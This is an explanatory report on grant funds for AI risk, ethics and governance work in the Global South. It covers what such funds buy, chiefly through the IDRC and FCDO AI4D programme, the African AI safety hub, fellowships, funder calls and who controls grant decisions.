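# Funds for Global South partners in AI risk, ethics and governance: design, spending and evaluation

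## What these funds are and why they exist

An inclusion fund is a grant programme that pays people and institutions in under-represented regions, mainly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, to work on AI risks, ethics or governance. The term is descriptive, and the programmes go by their own names. A typical grantee is a university group, a digital-rights organisation or a think tank, and typical work would be auditing a government's welfare algorithm, building a safety test in Swahili or commenting on a draft law.

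### Terms

"Global South" has no official membership. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which scores 135 countries on how they govern AI, uses the term for the economies that the UN classes as developing. Aid agencies use a stricter definition, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) list of countries that may receive official development assistance (ODA), which is based mostly on income per head. The two definitions disagree on some countries that are active in AI governance. Chile and Uruguay hosted Latin America's first two ministerial summits on AI ethics, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), but both left the OECD list in 2018, so a donor government cannot ordinarily count a grant there as aid. Southern countries also differ in what they want. A 2026 report from Fudan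 University sorts them into four types, including the "development-first" states of the African Union and a "sovereignty-shaping" group that includes India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

Responsible AI is the aid funders' term for AI that is safe, inclusive, rights-based, ethical and sustainable. Adams and colleagues, for example, score countries on children's rights, labour protection and environmental effects as well as on security. AI safety is the narrower aim of preventing serious harm from AI systems, including misuse of advanced models and loss of control over them. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the new government AI safety institutes as studying frontier models (the most capable ones) for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse, but not monitoring systems already in use. Most inclusion funds finance responsible AI. An audit of a welfare algorithm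 may be a good use of that money but have almost no bearing on loss of control.

Some funders make grants directly. Others give a large sum to an intermediary organisation, which distributes it as smaller grants. This is called regranting. A project grant pays for a specified piece of work, while core funding can be spent as the organisation chooses, including on rent, salaries or research.

### Who pays, and since when

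Companies want to learn how their products behave in markets they understand poorly and to gain credibility with governments there. Aid agencies, such as Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), want AI to serve development in the countries they assist. Foundations mostly want to fund what neither markets nor governments will. Badr Jafar, the Emirati envoy for philanthropy, includes local-language data, independent evaluation and institutions that take a decade to build in this category (quoted in Khaleej Times, *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI*, 2026).

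Around 2017, American donors set up the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. The OECD adopted international AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, did so in 2021. In 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit, and Latin American and Caribbean governments issued the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics. In 2024 the African Union adopted a continental AI strategy, the Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI, and the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact. In 2025 African states endorsed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion AI fund, and the UN General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 India became the first country in the Global South to host a summit in the series Britain had started. Narayanan and Danish, in a brief for the South Centre, count 92 signatories to the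 resulting declaration by March and report that the UN Secretary-General called in New Delhi for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. In July the UN dialogue met for the first time, in Geneva, and Adams and colleagues published the second edition of their index with money from AI4D, a programme of IDRC and FCDO.

### The imbalance behind the funds

The gap is widest in computing power. According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's new scientific body, the United States holds 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13. Investors put $258.7 billion of venture capital into AI that year, 61% of all venture investment worldwide. Under 1% of AI investment goes to social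 impact, according to Khaleej Times.

Research is more dispersed, but still uneven. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. American authors contributed to 21% of them, Chinese authors to 12% and Indian authors to 4%. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten. India's output grew almost sixteenfold over the period, but its articles averaged 13 citations, compared with 48 for American articles. The count excludes work in Spanish, Portuguese, French and Arabic, so it understates some regions' output. On AI governance, the bibliometric review *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) finds the United States most active, followed by China, the United Kingdom and Australia. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers on AI bias, a central responsible-AI topic, and found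 that 48.7% had American first authors. The American share was higher, at 58.3%, in general fairness research, which supplies definitions and benchmarks to the other areas.

Checks on AI systems in use are even scarcer. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia in a decade. Latin American public bodies alone have at least 234 documented algorithms.

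Representation in AI governance is harder to measure. The UN panel cites a UN trade agency's count of 118 countries, mostly Southern, that take no part in the major AI governance discussions. Formal attendance has since improved. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva in the same few weeks that the G7 brought AI executives to meet its leaders. Eight of the UN panel's forty members come from African countries. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in the UN's annual debate in 2026, up from five in 2022. Expert and technical forums remain more closed. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that the only speakers from the Global South at the Security Council's AI session that September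 were state representatives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count two Southern members, Kenya and Singapore, among the eleven in the international network of safety institutes, while Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, counts only Kenya.

### Seeing risks that outsiders miss

The first argument for paying Southern partners is that people close to an AI system notice failures its designers cannot. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, traces such failures to three blind spots in Northern-led AI governance. This governance treats Southern countries as consumers of AI and seldom as producers, which leaves them little leverage over design or redress. It also treats AI as a technical object, although social habits shape both the data and the effects. Finally, it promotes principles such as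 openness and explainability, which assume access and agency that many users lack.

Herders in Kiambu County, Kenya, used an American image model to spot malnourished cattle. Its developers had trained it on Holstein, Angus and Hereford animals, so it kept labeling leaner local breeds, such as the Boran and Sahiwal, as malnourished. The herders could not trace the error to the training data, as a developer could have, because they did not know what the data contained. In India, a fraud-detection tool removed 1.9 million claimants from a welfare roll. A recheck of 200,000 cases found that 15,000, or 7.5%, had been wrongly removed. Frontline officials had believed the software over the documents people brought them. Tanzania's government found that road-assessment algorithms trained on smooth American and European roads failed on Tanzanian roads, more than 95% of which are partially paved dirt.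 It worked with researchers to label a new dataset by hand.

These are responsible-AI harms, but the argument also applies to AI safety in one respect. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards against misuse may not fit local patterns, such as scams run through mobile money in East Africa. Models can also miss the meaning of everyday phrases. At the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that a health chatbot could miss an emergency because the local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water" (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026).

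This evidence shows that systems fail outside the setting they were built for, but not that a local grantee finds failures a well-funded outsider would miss. Eticas, the auditing organisation behind Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper, has its roots in Barcelona, yet it found that a Latin American child-welfare model that scored 3.9 million children was in practice detecting poverty. Outsiders often lack access and a continued presence. Eticas delivered its report on the model in March 2020, but the full document has never been published. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, could not get access, and published its methodology and human rights findings instead. In Buenos Aires, two civil society organisations, ODIA and CELS, brought a constitutional challenge to a facial recognition system. The law limited searches to people on a fugitive list,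 but court-ordered examinations showed that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on it, and the system was declared unconstitutional. These cases come from different legal systems and prove little on their own, but they suggest that a local partner's legal standing and continued presence may matter more to a fund than any special ability to spot risks.

### Making rules legitimate

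Schoemaker (2026) argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that standards reflect the assumptions of their writers and that everyone else bears the burden of adapting. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, made the political version of this argument to the Security Council, objecting to developing countries being "mere recipients" of norms they had too little part in shaping. On this view, countries will evade or ignore a rule that most of them had no part in making.

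However, participation does not reliably lead to consent. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, but Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. Consent from the South does not bind the countries that build the models, either. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the approach proposed in Geneva cannot constrain the United States or China, and that shared technical baselines among other countries are more promising. Costa Rica suggested a minimum shared baseline by 2027, which could include common terminology, compatible incident reporting and multilingual evaluation methods.

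A think tank with a foreign grant cannot consent on behalf of its country as a government can, and critics can say that it speaks for its funder. The legitimacy argument therefore supports paying for technical advisers to Southern delegations, or for public consultation in Southern countries, more strongly than it supports paying for research papers.

### Enforcing what others agree

National regulators, courts and procurement offices have to apply whatever their governments sign. Adams and colleagues give the best available measure of how far they do. They found that 126 of 135 governments show some commitment to responsible AI. Where a framework is active, they found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South. In the South, 78% of framework cases are non-binding, compared with 42% in the North, so in many places regulators have nothing to enforce yet.

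Whether grants can fix this shortage depends on its cause, and informed people disagree about that. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call it a funding problem, because skills follow paid demand and nobody requires or pays for scrutiny of deployed systems. They audit for a living, so their claim calls for some caution, though their count of audits is consistent with it. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues in a foreword to the index that Southern governments lack bargaining power more than skill, because they must regulate technologies they depend on and cannot replace. If Dhar is right, training regulators will change little, and a joint negotiating position among several countries might change more. The UN panel finds that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up.

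### The case for spending near the laboratories

Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and the UN panel observes that these firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. An evaluator who changes one laboratory's release decision affects every user of the model, whereas a grantee who improves a national AI strategy affects one country, and the strategy may not be carried out. A donor concerned about loss of control or catastrophic misuse might therefore reduce more risk per dollar by funding work in San Francisco, London or Beijing.

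Nobody appears to have measured how the two uses of money compare, so the objection rests on reasoning alone. Its force depends on what the donor would have funded instead. Official development assistance must by definition aim at the welfare of developing countries, so it would not have gone to the laboratories. The alternative to an aid-financed AI grant is usually a clinic or a school. Foundations and companies can move their money freely, so they do have to answer the objection.

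Where a fund should spend also depends on which harms it targets. Wrongful welfare cuts happen where a government deploys a system, so spending near the developer would often miss them. For a fund that targets the safety of advanced AI, the case for spending near developers is strong, unless grantees elsewhere produce something developers or their overseers can use, such as tests of whether a model's safeguards hold in Yoruba or Bengali. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, strengthen the case for work elsewhere because their developers can't monitor use or intervene after release.

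### The theory of change

A theory of change is the stated chain from money to results, with the assumptions that hold it together. It separates outputs, the things grantees produce, from outcomes, the things that change because of them. Most inclusion funds rely on some version of this one:

1. A funder commits money and settles what it will buy and who controls it. See *Deciding what the money pays for* and *Deciding who runs the fund and who controls it*.
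2. The fund finds partners who have the ability and standing to do the work but lack the means. See *Setting eligibility and choosing partners*.
3. Partners hire people and carry out research, audits, training or advocacy, provided the grants are large, long and flexible enough. See *Setting grant size and length, and counting the cost* and *Running the partnership and planning for the funder's exit*.
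4. They produce outputs, such as papers, datasets or legal drafts, that would not otherwise exist. See *Measuring whether research output changed*.
5. Regulators, negotiators, courts or AI developers use those outputs.
6. An outcome follows: a law, a purchasing rule or a model's safeguards change. See *Measuring whether policy changed*, which also takes in step 5.
7. Fewer people come to harm. This is the impact, and the hardest step to observe, because a harm that never happened leaves no record.

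The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI has nearly the same plan. Its convenor, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, wants local evidence to inform benchmarks, benchmarks to inform government procurement, and procurement to shape what companies sell. At the same launch, Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer at the technology firm Cognizant, pointed to the plan's weakness. He said that companies do not build safety into their financial planning and that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A fund can pay for everything up to step 4, but someone else has to provide the incentive to act on the results.

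## Deciding what the money pays for

A fund can pay for research projects, policy units that advise governments, university laboratories, fellowships and training, seats at meetings, or datasets and computing power, or it can provide core funding. These take effect at very different speeds, and some produce little governance work unless the grant agreement requires it. AI4D, the IDRC and FCDO programme, funds almost all of them, so its portfolio is a good place to start.

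### What AI4D buys

AI4D funds responsible AI in general, and AI safety is a small and recent part of its work. It began in 2020 as AI4D Africa, with CAD 20 million from IDRC and Sida, the Swedish aid agency. According to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, that money paid for three policy research hubs (one French- and two English-language), three laboratories at public universities and nearly 100 locally led innovations.

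The second phase started in 2024 and runs to March 2029. FCDO's *Annual Review* (2025) puts its value at £63.6 million, with £53 million from FCDO and the rest from IDRC. Some sources give a smaller total of £58 million, which matches the sum of two announcements in AI4D's timeline: £38 million at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and £20 million in 2024 for expansion into the Indo-Pacific. The £20 million probably excludes IDRC's share of the expansion, which IDRC gives as CAD 6.9 million on top of CAD 34.7 million from Britain.

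The two agencies spent £7.5 million in the year to March 2025. FCDO spent 86% of its share on research and dissemination, mostly as grants, 9.1% on indirect costs and 4.9% on running the programme. By then it had paid out only £6.5 million of its £53 million, leaving most of the money to be spent in years when Britain is cutting aid. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, found only one budget line for digital work in FCDO's allocations for the three years from 2026/27, worth £70 million, and could not establish whether AI4D's money comes from it.

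The programme aims for responsible AI policies and laws, and for useful AI applications that reach many people. FCDO sorts the work into five pillars: AI policy and governance; data; talent and skills; innovation; and scale. IDRC counts four because it groups data and skills as "fundamentals". Only the policy pillar is governance work in the strict sense. When FCDO scores the programme's outputs, policy research and its use carry 46% of the weight, talent 23%, innovation 18% and data 13%. These weights don't show how much of the budget each pillar gets, because FCDO breaks down its spending by type of cost.

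FCDO counts 12 laboratories in 11 African countries: two in Senegal and one each in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Mali, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. IDRC is the sole funder of the laboratories in Burkina Faso and Mali, and those in Ethiopia and Nigeria had not yet opened in April 2025. That may be why IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes a laboratory that joined later that year as the twelfth. IDRC has since counted 13. The three policy hubs are in Senegal (for West and Central Africa), Kenya (for East Africa) and South Africa (for Southern Africa). AI4D also pays for networks that develop applications in farming, health and gender equality, and the health networks extend to Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

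The Asian part is newer. In February 2026, LIRNEasia, a digital policy think tank based in Sri Lanka, began leading the Asia AI4D Observatory with the East-West Management Institute, the JustJobs Network and EngageMedia (LIRNEasia, 2026). The observatory's budget is CAD 2,998,300 over 36 months (IDRC, *Asia AI4D Observatory*). The partners plan to map AI applications across the region, write case studies of those that address development problems, and produce policy research and tools for governments.

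After the consultancy Genesis Analytics evaluated the first phase, IDRC and FCDO began paying for coordination too. One grant pays the African Observatory on Responsible AI to align the policy hubs' dealings with governments, and another pays the Ghanaian laboratory to get the other laboratories working together. Grantees in a dozen countries will not coordinate without funding, so a new fund of that size should budget for it from the start.

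### Research projects and policy units

A research grant pays for new evidence. For example, Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) describes how researchers at the centre's African Observatory added questions about AI to a nationally representative survey of South Africans. From 3,095 interviews, they found that about two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what the term means. A regulator planning a public consultation could use that result as soon as it came out. Academic publication is slower. In the first year of AI4D's second phase, its grantees produced 19 working papers and conference papers but only two journal articles.

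Research grants typically fail because no official, judge or company wanted the findings. AI4D's theory of change assumes that governments and funders will want more research and evidence as AI spreads. If they don't, the researchers can deliver everything they promised without changing anything. A funder can reduce this risk by asking applicants to name the office or court that would use the findings and to show that someone there wants them.

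Policy units put the relationship with government first. The grant pays for standing staff who can comment on a draft, brief a minister or compare other countries' laws at short notice. In its first phase AI4D gave such partners between CAD 300,000 and CAD 1.2 million each, according to IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research*. Research ICT Africa, in South Africa, and CIPIT, at Strathmore University in Kenya, are research organisations, while Niyel, in Senegal, is an advocacy firm that builds a network of francophone researchers and trains policymakers. AI4D also paid the African Union's development agency to prepare a model AI policy for member states, which gave the programme a partner inside the system it hoped to influence.

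How soon a policy unit has an effect depends on the government's timetable. If a ministry is already drafting a strategy, experienced staff can affect the text within months. Otherwise they may wait years. AI4D's grantees contributed to several national strategies and to the African Union's continental one, but a strategy is a limited achievement if, like most Southern frameworks, it is not binding. If a unit's funding ends when a strategy is published, it will miss the work of turning that strategy into procurement rules or a regulator's guidance. The unit also has a conflict of interest to manage, since staff who need access to a ministry will find it harder to criticise how that ministry uses AI.

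### Laboratories, fellowships and training

Funding a university laboratory should increase the supply of skilled people, but it takes the longest of the options on the list to have an effect. In 2021 IDRC and Sida offered CAD 1 million per laboratory over three years to public universities in the poorer countries of sub-Saharan Africa. A doctoral student who starts in the second year of such a grant will probably still be studying when it ends.

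The main risk for a fund interested in governance is that a productive laboratory will work on something else. The Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, in Ghana, is among AI4D's most productive. It has made datasets of Ghanaian accents and crop diseases, and its researchers are developing an AI-enabled wheelchair. Its principal investigator contributed to Ghana's AI strategy, and FCDO's Ghana office pays separately for more policy work, but most of the laboratory's output is applied computer science. IDRC calls the new laboratory in Cape Town the first in the network dedicated to policy and governance. A funder who wants audits or legal analysis from a laboratory therefore has to include posts for that work in the grant.

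The Ghanaian laboratory has also won €1.03 million from the French embassy for AI in agriculture, health, energy and education. FCDO treats this as a success. The money helps the laboratory survive, but it also gives another donor a say over what the laboratory works on.

Training is much quicker to deliver, but its effects are harder to trace. The Global Center on AI Governance planned a free online course on responsible AI for 200 people and accepted more than 1,000 registrations when too many applied. It also runs certificate courses with three South African universities. Registrations are good evidence of demand, but they do not show that people finished the course or used what they learned. Short courses help most when people's jobs already involve the subject, such as staff of a data protection authority who must soon rule on an AI system. When a course fails to help other trainees,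 it is usually because they cannot use the training in their jobs.

Fellowships and scholarships avoid part of that problem because they pay people to do the work. They can still fail if too few people apply. The African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS), a Kenyan think tank funded by AI4D, set up AI research scholarships for people with disabilities. Few women with disabilities applied, and the organisers had to redesign the call.

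### Seats at meetings

Paying for travel works faster than anything else on the list. The Global Majority AI Fellowship, from the Washington office of Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, supported civil society experts from the Global South to attend the UN dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026. It covered international travel, local transport and up to three nights' accommodation, and offered help with registration, accreditation and visibility, according to *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance* (2026) from CADE, a civil society alliance on digital policy.

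The list includes no pay for the weeks of preparation before a meeting. That preparation matters because delegations usually arrive with positions their governments have already settled, so a speaker who comes without proposed wording, or without having talked to any delegation beforehand, can influence little. No published study appears to trace wording in an international AI text to a participant whose attendance was funded. Other funders could copy the fellowship's link between the Geneva meeting and the dialogue's second session, in New York in May 2027, which gives fellows time to follow up on contacts.

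A fund could also invite officials. The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network brings together policymakers from Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda, with the Global Center on AI Governance as its secretariat. Its members held a closed-door discussion of AI regulation and safety at the Indian summit. If the aim is a joint negotiating position, the money is probably better spent on a secretariat like this one than on more speakers.

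### Datasets and compute

Datasets should change what local researchers and developers can build or test. A team can make a small one within a year. The usual failure is to pay only for creating the data, as Lacuna Fund did with its original grants. The fund pays for open machine-learning datasets in the Global South and has more than 67 of them. Its first grants left a gap in "uptake and use", so a later call for proposals, ACTS's *AI4D Innovation Scaling Challenge*, offers money to train models and build tools with the existing datasets. A fund can avoid paying twice by deciding who will use a dataset when it chooses the dataset.

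Most local-language data helps people build AI rather than govern it. The exception is test data, such as a collection of harmful requests in Hausa or Tamil with agreed standards for judging a model's replies. A fund with a risk mandate should prefer test data to another general-purpose speech collection.

Computing power is expensive and slow to arrive. Under AI4D, the University of Cape Town will host what IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative* describes as the continent's first AI cluster solely for development research at universities. UCT AI Initiative's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) announced the plan in March. Thwani's *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the partners held their first project workshop on 7 and 8 May. Such hardware loses value quickly and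 needs power, cooling and technicians long after the purchase, so a grant that covers only the machines risks failure. Credits from cloud companies are quicker to arrange but raise questions about control.

Safety researchers need some compute, for example to run open-weight models and test their safeguards. They can usually rent it by the hour. Owning a cluster makes sense for a funder that wants to build research capacity in general.

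### Core funding

Core funding should help an organisation last longer and choose its work more freely, but its immediate effect is to pay salaries. AI Safety South Africa, a small organisation in Cape Town, received $117,000 in general support from Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, according to Manifund's fundraising page *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. It had also won a $134,000 research grant from Britain's AI Security Institute and was raising money for a fellowship. The general support may not have led to the research grant, but an organisation without paid staff could hardly have applied for the other funding.

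AI4D mostly funds projects. IDRC gives even its Asian observatory a project number and a 36-month term, although monitoring a field has no end point. Projects let an aid agency show its auditors what it bought. With core funding, the funder may be unable to say what its money changed, and a grantee that depends on one large supporter may have to close if that supporter changes strategy. Core funding suits organisations whose record the funder already trusts, but it is a poor way to find out whether a new organisation can deliver.

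### How hubs pass money on

AI4D uses hubs to reach grantees too small or too numerous for IDRC to manage directly. In its innovation networks, IDRC chooses a hub through an open call. The hub then holds its own competition, funds the winners and supports them while they work. According to IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading innovation research*, the climate hub, under the West African research centre WASCAL, is expected to support eight to ten projects and as many master's students, and the agriculture hub planned for ten projects. Villgro Africa, which runs a separate small-grants scheme for entrepreneurs, chose 11 in its first round. ACTS, itself a grantee, offers money and technical help to teams whose AI products are already in use, according to its *AI4D Innovation Scaling Challenge FAQs*.

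The planned coordination hub for Asia uses the same method for laboratories. IDRC's *AI4D labs coordination hub for Asia* budgets CAD 2,932,300 over 36 months for the hub and three laboratories, to be chosen by competition. Most of the money will go to the laboratories, but even if all of it did, each would get less than CAD 980,000, slightly below what IDRC and Sida offered each African laboratory in 2021.

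The policy hubs have a different job. They mainly research, advise and convene, and the word "hub" in their case does not imply regranting.

Passing money through a hub adds a second round of selection, which takes time. A year into AI4D's second phase, its innovation networks were still in the early stages of choosing projects. The hub also helps decide what the money pays for, because it writes the second call for proposals. If the hub requests prototypes, the fund will pay for prototypes, whatever the original agreement said about governance. A funder who cares about the balance between the two should agree on selection criteria with the hub before transferring the money.

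### What money for AI safety buys

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is the main safety project that AI4D funds. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative leads it with the Global Center on AI Governance, with funding from IDRC and FCDO. Much of the money goes to teaching. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists plans for an interdisciplinary AI safety course and a mathematical one at honours level (a one-year degree after the bachelor's), workshops in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), quarterly hackathons and a diplomacy curriculum for African policymakers. The hub has places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* also lists open-access research and risk-detection tools in several African languages.

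Its targets, listed in the UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes*, are modest enough to check: at least six publications, training for at least 20 researchers from seven or more countries, and "tangible influence" on policy in at least two African countries.

The hub's work uses a broad meaning of safety, however, so donors should not rely on its name alone. A major stream of its current research concerns harms to women and girls, such as those from AI-generated images. Its researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" and compile a register of the harms people report. The Global Center on AI Governance's earlier paper on an African agenda for AI safety also covers disinformation, surveillance, bias, cybercrime and job losses. This is valuable responsible-AI work, but a donor worried about loss of control would find the technical course and the red-teaming closest to its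 purpose, and should ask what share of a grant would go to them.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is a coalition, so funding it pays for joint evidence and advocacy. Its fifteen member organisations include Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Masakhane African Languages Hub. In a submission to the UN dialogue, the network asked for safety tests designed for local conditions and for evaluators independent of the companies. Its largest announced product is the *Global South AI Safety Report*, in which it will examine how people build and use AI systems in these countries, classify the resulting harms and identify gaps in existing safety frameworks. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) announced the project in May, with the first edition planned for publication before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. Until the report appears, the network's value to a funder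 rests on its members and plans.

AI Safety South Africa's fellowship is the closest of the three to research on advanced AI. It covers cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. From January to April 2026, ten fellows worked in Cape Town with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions. Their subjects included the safety of systems with many interacting AI agents and "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could gradually lose influence as AI takes over their roles. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, one fellow built a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can identify when it is appropriate to share private information. The foundation, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for the programme.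 Stipends made up almost half of the planned cost of about $20,500 per fellow.

This money produced safety research within three months, which none of the other purchases could do. It is less clear how much it improved inclusion. About one in a hundred applicants got in, and the fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. The organisers also wanted to make Cape Town an international centre for AI safety, and a mixed group suits that aim. A funder that wants to support African careers would need to reserve places and pay for jobs afterwards, because otherwise the strongest graduates may well take posts in London or California.

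### What funders ask for and what they say they value

Deciding what to pay for doesn't help if the call for proposals attracts something else. In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in programmes that apply AI to social problems such as disease and climate change. They searched Google for combinations of terms about social good, AI and funding, then followed references from the 296 links returned. They kept documents that came directly from funders and gave details such as amounts and eligibility rules. The final 35 documents, from 23 funders, included 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements, and represented about $410 million. Nine documents concerned Africa. Two of the researchers independently coded three documents to develop themes. The team then applied the themes to the rest and arranged them on a spectrum from "techno-centric"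 to "balanced".

Nearly all the funders said that they wanted lasting benefits for communities. Many then asked for something narrower:

- **Outcomes.** Google's AI Impact Challenge required applicants to use AI and suggested measuring progress by speed, accuracy, cost or scalability. Funders seldom said who would decide whether a community had benefited.
- **Applicants.** A UNICEF call looked for profit-making start-ups with a working prototype and had no requirement to involve the people affected. The Rockefeller Foundation announced $5.5 million for satellite data and AI in Africa and gave it to two organisations with researchers based in the United States.
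- **Participation.** Where funders expected community involvement at all, it usually meant consultation late in the project, after others had chosen the problem and the tool.
- **Support.** Technical training and computing power were standard offers. None of the 35 documents mentioned training in how to work with communities.
- **Duration.** Projects lasted from three months to five years, with a median of a year and a half, and funders rarely offered money for maintenance after launch.

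AI4D's first phase shows both good and bad practice. In its call on AI for climate action, AI4D described particular African droughts and wildfires and asked applicants how they had involved the intended beneficiaries, which Lin and colleagues count in its favour. But it also told grantees to find their own money to keep the innovation going. Some funders did better by scoring applications against their values. Wellcome's mental health prize for Africa gave 10% of an application's marks to community engagement, and Lacuna Fund judged proposals partly on whether local people would maintain and use the data.

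The study is a limited guide because it covers what funders wrote, which may differ from what they paid for, and because an English-language web search will miss many programmes. It mostly uses "several" or "many" where a count would have helped, and it starts from the view that these partnerships contain power imbalances. It examined applications of AI, so its results carry over to governance funds only by analogy, though the analogy is close. A governance fund that says it wants better laws but scores applicants on their publication record will mostly get publications. Before issuing a call, its staff could show the draft scoring sheet to someone who has not seen the strategy and ask them what the fund is trying to pay for.

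### Matching the spending to the goal

No study compares these purchases directly, so the times and priorities below are judgements based on the cases above. Some goals need two purchases, such as a seat at a meeting and paid time to prepare for it.

| Goal of the fund | What to buy first | When a change could appear | Usual failure | What to put in the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a law or strategy now in drafting | A policy unit with access to the ministry | Months to two years | The text binds nobody | Staff time for implementation after adoption |
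| Expose harm from a system in use | A research project with a local legal or campaigning partner | One to three years | No access to the system, or nobody acts on the findings | An intended user, and money for legal work |
| Build lasting national expertise | A university laboratory with scholarships | Five years or more | The laboratory turns to general applications | Dedicated governance or safety posts |
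| Influence an international text | Advisers to delegations or a joint secretariat, then seats for civil society | One or two negotiating sessions | People attend without proposals | Paid preparation and follow-up |
| Make models safer in local languages | Test datasets and people to run the tests | One to three years | Developers and regulators ignore the results | An agreement with a developer or regulator to receive them |
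| Bring new researchers into the safety of advanced AI | Fellowships with experienced mentors | Months for first results, years for careers | Fellows find no work in the region | Reserved places and money for later posts |
| Keep a proven organisation independent | Core funding | At once for survival, years for influence | The funder cannot tell what changed | A few agreed goals for the whole organisation |

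## Deciding who runs the fund and who controls it

Whoever writes a fund's call for proposals largely determines what the fund pays for, so a donor has to decide early who will write it. A company can run its own programme, several donors can pool their money under an outside administrator, or a public agency can make grants itself. Any of them can also give a large sum to an organisation in the Global South, which regrants it. The table shows who usually holds each of four powers under these arrangements, though contracts vary and many programmes combine two arrangements.

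| Power | Company's own programme | Pooled fund with an outside administrator | Public agency | Southern intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | The company | The donors, in the founding terms | The agency, within its government's policy | The intermediary, within the donor's terms |
| Choosing grantees | Company staff or a partner they appoint | The administrator, with advisers | Agency staff | The intermediary's staff or panel |
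| Seeing results first | The company, if the contract requires drafts | The administrator | The agency's programme officers | The intermediary |
| Stopping the money | The company | The donors between rounds, the administrator during a grant | The government, through its budget | The donor or the intermediary |

### A company's own programme

Google's Digital Futures Project is the clearest example of a company paying for policy research. Google funds think tanks and universities through Google.org, its philanthropic arm. The fund began with $20 million. Gosselink (2023), in *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI*, listed the questions it would explore: how AI affects security, how it affects work and the economy, and which governance structures best promote "responsible AI innovation". In *Supporting AI Innovation*, on its public policy website, Google says it hopes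 the research will help shape "pro-innovation frameworks". The company has therefore stated what kind of answer it hopes for, although a grantee may still conclude that a technology needs strict limits.

In late 2023 Google announced six grants for Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Google's *6 nonprofits shaping AI policy* describes the projects:

- The African Leadership University Foundation would study how AI can address poverty, hunger and disease, and propose governance frameworks.
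- The Startup Nation Policy Institute in Israel would look for sectors where AI could drive growth.
- The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in the United Arab Emirates would examine AI governance across its region.
- VoteLGBT in Brazil would explain how AI can help identify and fight political violence against LGBT people.
- The Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo would study AI governance and business use in Brazil.
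- The Wilson Center would investigate how AI can boost Latin American growth and suggest policies to promote its adoption.

All six concern responsible AI or economic policy, and none covers loss of control over advanced systems. A grant for a region did not always go to an organisation there, since the Wilson Center is based in Washington.

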